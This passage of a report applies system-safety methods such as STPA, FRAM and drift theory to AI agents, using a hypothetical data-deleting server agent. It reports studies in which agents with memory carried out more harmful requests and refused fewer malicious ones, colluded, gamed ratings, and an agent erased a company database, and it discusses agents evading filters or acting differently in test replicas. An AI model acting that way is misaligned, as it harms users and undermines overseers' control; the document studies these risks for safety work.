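| Shao and colleagues | Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | Requests for malicious code that the agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o's memory of harmless web tasks | Harmful web requests that the agent carried out | 37% | 50% |
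| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory of harmless web tasks | Harmful web requests that the agent carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Han and colleagues | A small Qwen model's memory of easy problems | Hard problems on which the agent used the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% |

The coding agent in the first row had stored only summaries of strategies from ordinary programming work. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat its memories as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9% of the malicious requests, still far below its initial rate. The workflow in the second row, which also looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could be the most harmful one.

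The speed of the change varied. Models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves became less safe gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers tested it on only ten requests at a time, so the exact timing is unreliable, but one rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the change. Their results on tools are weaker evidence of erosion because the experiment had no earlier, safer version of the agents for comparison. Those agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

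Zhao and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the explanation for their results. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests when its memory kept growing, but 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, which was almost the same as at the start. The content of the memories therefore mattered, although every one came from a harmless task. Such memories record how to complete a task but rarely include when to stop.

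Part of the increase, however, came from cases where a memory merely helped the model format its commands correctly, so it completed a harmful task it would previously have bungled. These made up 39% of the newly unsafe cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated household tasks. In them, the agent had become more competent but no less restrained. The models in all three studies are old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But harmful behavior rose in all 21 comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made between agents with a fixed memory and agents without one.

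### Does a learning agent migrate?

The experiment by Han and colleagues comes closest to Rasmussen's cost gradient. Solving a mathematics problem with a coding tool cost 0.7 units, and solving it by reasoning alone cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than

(0.7 − 0.2) / reward

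This is 42 percentage points for an easy problem and 10 for a hard one. The agents practised on easy problems, where skipping the tool was usually the better choice, and carried the habit over to hard ones. The small Qwen model in the table, which had extra training to encourage tool use, also became less accurate on hard problems (from 59.2% to 45.2%). GPT-4.1-mini changed much less. Its tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%, mostly in the first round.

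The tool was not a safety rule, but the server agent could learn the same lesson from trial restores. They take time and almost always succeed, so an agent that learns from its own results could stop running them before it ever sees one fail. In this sense, a learning agent can migrate towards the boundary of safe operation, as Rasmussen describes. It tries variations, feedback favours those that take less time or effort, and nothing shows it where the boundary is.

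Unlike a workforce, an agent can be allowed to cross the boundary in a replica of the company's servers, where deleting the only copy of some data harms nobody. Rasmussen recommends making boundaries visible and letting people practise near them, because people tend to use up a wider safety margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Another experiment by Han and colleagues offers some support for this. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. Collusion spread when two or four agents were enough, but early failures deterred it when six or eight were needed. A risk of practising in a replica is that the agent may learn to tell it from the real servers and behave differently in each.

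The company can also reset the agent to an earlier version. This doesn't restore deleted records, and the agent may drift again if the cost signal stays the same. A version from March also has March's notes about which disks hold the backups, so a reset can leave the agent with outdated information about the servers.

An agent that never learns does not migrate, but the people around it can, and Rasmussen's theory applies to them without adjustment. An engineer who has approved 500 sound requests may read the next one less carefully, and her manager may give the agent wider permissions because nothing has gone wrong.

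### Is adaptation a danger or a source of safety?

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel takes a more favourable view of adaptation. In an approach he calls Safety-II, he argues that work usually goes well mainly because people make everyday adjustments, and that safety specialists should study what goes right as well as what goes wrong. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls this "a giant step backward". She agrees that flexibility and resilience matter, but argues that designers have to build them into the whole system and can't leave operators to supply them. She also accuses Hollnagel of attacking a caricature, writing that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that anyone could foresee and prevent everything.

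Their practical advice differs less than this suggests. Leveson complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages criticising existing methods and then recommends keeping them alongside his own. In her earlier book, Leveson allows people flexibility in how they achieve safety goals, as long as they don't violate those goals. The two still disagree about how far to rely on the person at the controls when something unforeseen happens.

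Leveson's argument is currently the stronger one for AI agents. A plant operator who improvises often shares the danger and may know why a rule exists. The agent that improvised at PocketOS erased the company's database. Experience has also been found to make agents more inclined to act than to refrain, which is another reason not to depend on their improvisation.

Hollnagel's advice to study what goes right is still useful, because drift towards the boundary happens over runs in which nothing goes wrong. An auditor who reads only incident reports will not discover that the agent stopped doing trial restores in May.

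### Checking the assumptions

Leveson's remedy starts with writing down the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. For example, the requirements for TCAS cover aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, and the recorded reason for this limit is the performance of aircraft at the time. If faster aircraft appear, engineers can find which parts of the analysis to redo.

Nancy Leveson doubts that any general set of leading indicators (early signs of rising risk) will work across an industry. Before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 measurements every month. An indicator is more useful if it shows that a particular assumption has stopped being true.

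| Assumption at the server company | Early sign that it no longer holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely asks to delete an only copy | The filter refuses more requests than it did in the first month | Suspend deletions and test the agent against its first approved version |
| Backups are on different disks from the live data | A weekly inventory finds both on one disk | Stop deletions there until one copy has moved |
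| The engineer examines each request she approves | She approves a test request that has no backup | Find out why, and reduce her workload if necessary |
| The agent's notes describe the present servers | A sample of the notes disagrees with the servers | Correct or remove the old notes |

The comparison in the first row must use the first approved version, because comparing with last week's version could miss a slow decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations it keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original compliance, although no single step looks alarming. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The refund agent shows that a decline can also be sudden.

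An indicator stops working if people or agents gain by keeping it low. Construction firms in California rewarded the workers who reported the fewest incidents, which gave workers a reason to hide small accidents. An agent rewarded for few refusals might likewise learn to avoid the filter.

Someone also has to act on the signs. At the time of the *Columbia* accident, NASA was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical ways the shuttle could fail and had not reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years. The server company could give every exception an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

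When the model is replaced, the company has to revise its analysis, but it can keep the losses, the hazards and the constraint on only copies. The analyst has to redo the loss scenarios that depend on how the agent behaves, repeat the tests, and check whether the new model can do things the old one couldn't, such as finding a way around the filter. The company should also have its supplier keep the current version available until this work is finished. Otherwise the model could change overnight and leave the company relying on an analysis of the old one, much as Ariane 5 relied on software written for Ariane 4.

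The strictest way to limit an agent's learning in service is to freeze its weights and memory and change them only after testing. Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change an agent makes to itself before it takes effect, and keeping earlier versions that are known to be safe. However, an agent with a frozen memory can't remember that a disk failed yesterday. The company could let the agent record such facts immediately but test any new lesson about how to work before the agent uses it. It could also limit how many memories the agent consults at once, because GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more memories.

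Adding examples of refusals to the agent's memory is a less reliable remedy. It made the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. A server agent that refuses too often might not clear a disk that is filling up, which could stop a service. The rule about sole copies is better kept in the storage service, where nothing the agent learns can alter it.

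## What have hazard analyses of machine-learning systems found?

Researchers have applied STPA to machine-learning systems in medicine, image generation, software development and vehicles. They have found many plausible hazards, but few checked whether the analysis made a system safer.

### What practitioners asked for in 2022

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained STPA for about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, then discussed the method for ten minutes. She did the same for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which engineers list the ways each part or step can fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to decide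 what to fix first.

The interviewees thought both methods would bring some order to often improvised work. They liked that STPA starts with the people a system could harm. But one research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA's second step requires. Others asked how the method would work for a large language model, which has no single defined use. The developer that rents out the model faces this problem, but the server company doesn't, because its agent has one job.

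Many of the obstacles had little to do with the method. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and the people who found a risk often had no power to make anyone fix it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Interviewees were interested in trying STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. They were giving first impressions and had no expertise in safety engineering, but it was reasonable to ask for that evidence.

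### Three systems and a guideline

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed three real uses of machine learning and drew three control structures for each. They used this experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

| System | Type of model | Some of the losses | A problem the analysis found |
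|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | Death or injury of a baby; loss of privacy | The data team may choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis |
| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | Injury; loss of comfort and autonomy | The pump may not release enough insulin |
| Images for planning videos | Text-to-image generator | Loss of creativity, diversity or quality | Model developers may have no way to report problems to the people who made the training dataset |

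The sepsis problem would be easy to miss because every part would work as specified. The hospital wants a warning before doctors suspect an infection. If the training data include, say, a test that doctors order only when they suspect an infection, the model could look accurate in trials and still give no earlier warning. The insulin problem, by contrast, is an ordinary equipment failure that FMEA would probably also find.

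PHASE changes STPA only slightly. It broadens the losses to include social harms and suggests finding them in existing lists of algorithmic harms. It also groups unsafe control actions by origin, such as a malfunction, a poor design decision or a communication failure between teams. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon conclude that the method's concepts and steps "readily apply" to AI systems.

They had much more information about some systems than others. For the image generator, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, while for the sepsis model they relied mainly on one published paper and a preliminary meeting with its developer. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. Four graduate students commented on a draft of the guideline, but nobody yet knows whether an engineer working alone with PHASE would find the same problems. The paper also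 warns that a poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance or help a company justify an unsafe design.

### Using a language model to find hazards

Cost was another obstacle, and Hong and colleagues tried to reduce it by using GPT-4o for much of the hazard analysis of their hiking assistant. With its help, they listed 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 losses those people might suffer and 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then used the model, with human supervision, to merge the hazards into 50.

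Some of these hazards were useful to identify. Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Others were hardly hazards. One, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing remedy rather than a state that leads to a loss. An analyst who starts there is likely to add a dashboard before asking what people need to learn from it.

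The low price does not include the time that human judgement takes. Reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 merged hazards, then examined one control action in detail. They admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support.

The paper tested whether a language model could help take one simple application through all four steps. No developers outside the team tried the process, and no safety engineer produced a separate list of hazards for comparison. The paper therefore does not estimate how many hazards the model missed or how much time it would save a working team. It is a position paper and presents the example as an illustration.

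### An AI company's coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues studied a situation more like the server company's, in which an AI company uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed a generic company of this kind from public documents, laws and research, and combined STPA with two other methods. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written description of a system for missing controllers, duties and feedback. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm.

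Using STECA, they found that published safety frameworks left four control actions without a named owner:

- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of AI
- reporting incidents

The frameworks also gave nobody the authority to contract deployment, although they gave someone the authority to expand it. These are gaps in the public record, and AI companies may well have assigned the duties internally. The gap in risk assessment is harder to excuse because the law requires such assessments, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. The server company can run the same check on itself. It should be able to name a person who can revoke each permission that someone can grant the agent.

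The STPA showed how a correct command to stop an agent can come too late. The person in charge may recognise the danger but have to wait for the organisation's approval, or may not hear about the problem in time. A search for broken parts or mistaken decisions could miss both cases.

FRAM produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken during normal work:

- Staff loosen several safeguards at about the same time, because the same pressure for productivity affects all of them.
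- A new model changes the agent overnight, while the safeguards still suit the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until people use them as the standard for judging its later work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and checks that the two agree, without judging the code independently.

Agent-written material could easily accumulate at the server company. Suppose the agent writes the maintenance manual and describes a queued backup job as a backup. New technicians would learn that definition, and an auditor who checked the agent's work against the manual would find nothing wrong.

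Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these patterns occurs in practice. This limitation matters most for FRAM, which analysts are supposed to base on observation of real work. They also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. This filtering is a good sign, since keeping every idea makes the important ones harder to find.

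They argue that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings. This is clearly right about the missing owners, because no test of a model can show who at the company may restrict it. But the findings may not have required STECA. An experienced manager who read the same documents carefully might also have noticed the missing owners, and the study had no such reader for comparison.

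### Did the AI have goals of its own?

An analysis can include an AI controller without covering the possibility that training gave it an unintended goal. The studies differ in how they treat this possibility.

| Study | Where the AI is in the control structure | How the study treats the AI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| *From Silos to Systems*, insulin system | Controller | A reward model guides the doses |
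| *RL-STPA*, delivery drone | Controller | Developers train the drone with rewards and correct it with more training |
| Hong and colleagues, hiking assistant | Controlled process | The AI is unreliable, with no goal of its own |
| Barrett and colleagues, AI under human control | Controlled process | An unintended goal appears as a false belief in the human controller |
| Carlucci and colleagues, coding agent | Both | None of the four drift patterns requires the agent to work against its safeguards |

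Rismani, Dobbe and Moon state that none of their cases involves an agentic AI. They describe the insulin system's reward model as its control algorithm, so a badly chosen reward would look like any other design error. The DeepSTPA study also listed an incomplete reward function as a developer's mistake. The Have Leash analysis relied on a filter that works regardless of the network's objective.

Of this group, Barrett and colleagues take unintended goals most seriously. They point out that an AI system can operate exactly as its training shaped it and still lead to hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also treat the agent as a controller, but they acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its safeguards would violate that assumption.

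In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an agent whose trustworthiness was unknown and found that the method could identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

Most of the published findings concern missing feedback, unclear duties and late commands, problems that STPA was designed to find in any organisation. They are useful to a company that deploys agents, but they don't show how reliably an analyst would recognise a misaligned agent.

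### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, the diagrams that reviewers used for the Mars Polar Lander. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to write software safety requirements, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS.

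| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took about 23% longer, so it produced slightly more per minute. The groups had two hours for each task, and those using STPA needed nearly all of it. They might have found more requirements with extra time.

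However, the measures are weaker than they look. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first one "recall", which normally means the share of all real problems that a method finds. Here it is the share of all the requirements the students reported, and the three figures add up to 100%. It cannot show how many requirements every group missed. A long list of trivial requirements would also score better than a short list of vital ones.

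The measure of types may favour STPA, because the researchers sorted the requirements partly by Leveson's own classification of control flaws. The effective sample was also smaller than 21, because each group submitted one joint list per task, leaving only three lists per method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems used machine learning. The experiment supports the claim that beginners can find more with STPA on conventional software, but whether this holds for professionals analysing an AI agent is an open question.

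Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a study by Leveson and colleagues that compared STPA with the aerospace industry's recommended process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the other process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so she was evaluating her own method, as DeepSTPA's developers were when they rated theirs. A comparison by an independent team equally skilled in both methods would be stronger evidence.

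### Would two analysts find the same hazards?

A company can't treat a finished list of findings as a property of the system if the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024), which examines CAST and two similar methods, notes that little is known about how reliable such methods are. STPA has shown only weak to moderate reliability when the same analysts repeated their work, although it identified more risks than the two methods tested beside it. Its validity, measured against a reference analysis, was also weak to moderate. If an analyst's own results vary this much, another analyst is unlikely to match them closely.

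Disagreement can be useful if the company measures it. Suppose two teams analyse the server agent separately. One lists a unsafe control actions, the other lists b, and m appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and every action is equally easy to find, a rough estimate of the total number is

a × b / m

If two teams each list 40 actions and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The teams have found 60 different actions between them, so they have probably missed about 20. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way.

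The true number missed is probably higher than this estimate. Teams with the same training tend to notice the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Two copies of one language model would be a particularly bad choice of teams. The estimate also leaves out actions that neither team could have found, such as those that depend on a part of the system missing from both diagrams. A small overlap is still a clear sign that a single list isn't enough.

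### Google's experience with conventional software

The most extensive industrial account comes from Google, which uses STPA to prevent outages. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than that quota. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed.

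The program waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert that a reduction was pending. The new quota then took effect, and a major outage followed. The engineers had put much more work into calculating quotas than into the information the calculation relied on. They say that STPA often reveals this imbalance.

The server company's seven-day holding area for deleted volumes could fail in the same way. It protects the records only if the engineer learns within those seven days that a volume was wrongly deleted. Sending her a message about each pending erasure would take almost no effort, and the company should test that the messages arrive.

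Google's article reports that STPA found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems and required "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". In an earlier pilot, which Mylius summarises, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis earlier.

These results are encouraging because the engineers worked on real systems and fixed some of what they found. But the results come from a company describing a method it had already adopted. Connecting a defect with an outage is easier after the outage has happened, and many of the hundreds of scenarios might never have caused one. Google does not report how many scenarios a conventional review would have found in the same time, or whether teams that used STPA later had fewer outages than teams that didn't.

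Google also found STPA difficult to spread. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were not enough to teach people to draw a useful control structure, especially at the right level of detail. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interested software engineers but didn't show them how to analyse their own systems. Only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended. Most people who took the workshop enjoyed it but did not try STPA on their own system afterwards.

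The practitioners predicted these difficulties in 2022. Google had them even though it had trainers, examples from its own systems and willing participants, which casts some doubt on the hope that a written guideline or a language model can replace an experienced analyst. The server company will probably need an expert for its first analysis. A small diagram may be enough at first. Holthaus describes a Google system that the team drew with only four boxes, and the diagram immediately showed that one controller lacked information it needed to make decisions.

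### What would show that the method prevents accidents?

None of the AI studies reports that a system had fewer accidents after an analysis. A few included tests as well as diagrams and lists, such as *RL-STPA* with its simulated flights, the calendar-agent study with its automated checker, and Constitutional Meta-STPA with its scored answers. Each of these tests shows that a hazard was real or that a remedy had some effect in an artificial setting, but none shows that STPA was needed to find the hazard.

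*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* suggests comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, but adds that such studies are difficult in practice. Serious accidents are too rare for a small study. Suppose one company in ten would lose customer data in a given year, and STPA would halve that rate. A one-year trial would need about 430 companies that used STPA and 430 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The agents would probably change several times during the trial.

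The available evidence still justifies a few weeks of analysis for an agent that can permanently destroy data, because losing the records would be much worse than spending that time. A missing owner or a broken feedback channel is worth fixing whether or not another method would have found it. The company should not treat a completed analysis as evidence that the agent is safe, or relax the rule in the storage service because the analyst found no other problems.

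A test with planted flaws would be much cheaper than a trial with real accidents. The organisers could build a copy of the server system and hide perhaps 20 problems in it, such as a false backup report or a permission that nobody can revoke. In some copies, the agent could be trained further to value free disk space above the records. Several teams would use STPA, and others of similar experience would use FMEA or their own judgement, all with the same documents and number of hours.

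The organisers would count the planted flaws each team found, its false alarms, and the real problems it found that nobody had planted. They could then run the agent in the copy to see which predicted losses occurred. The test would also show whether teams using STPA notice an agent with the wrong goal, or only the faulty reports and permissions around it.
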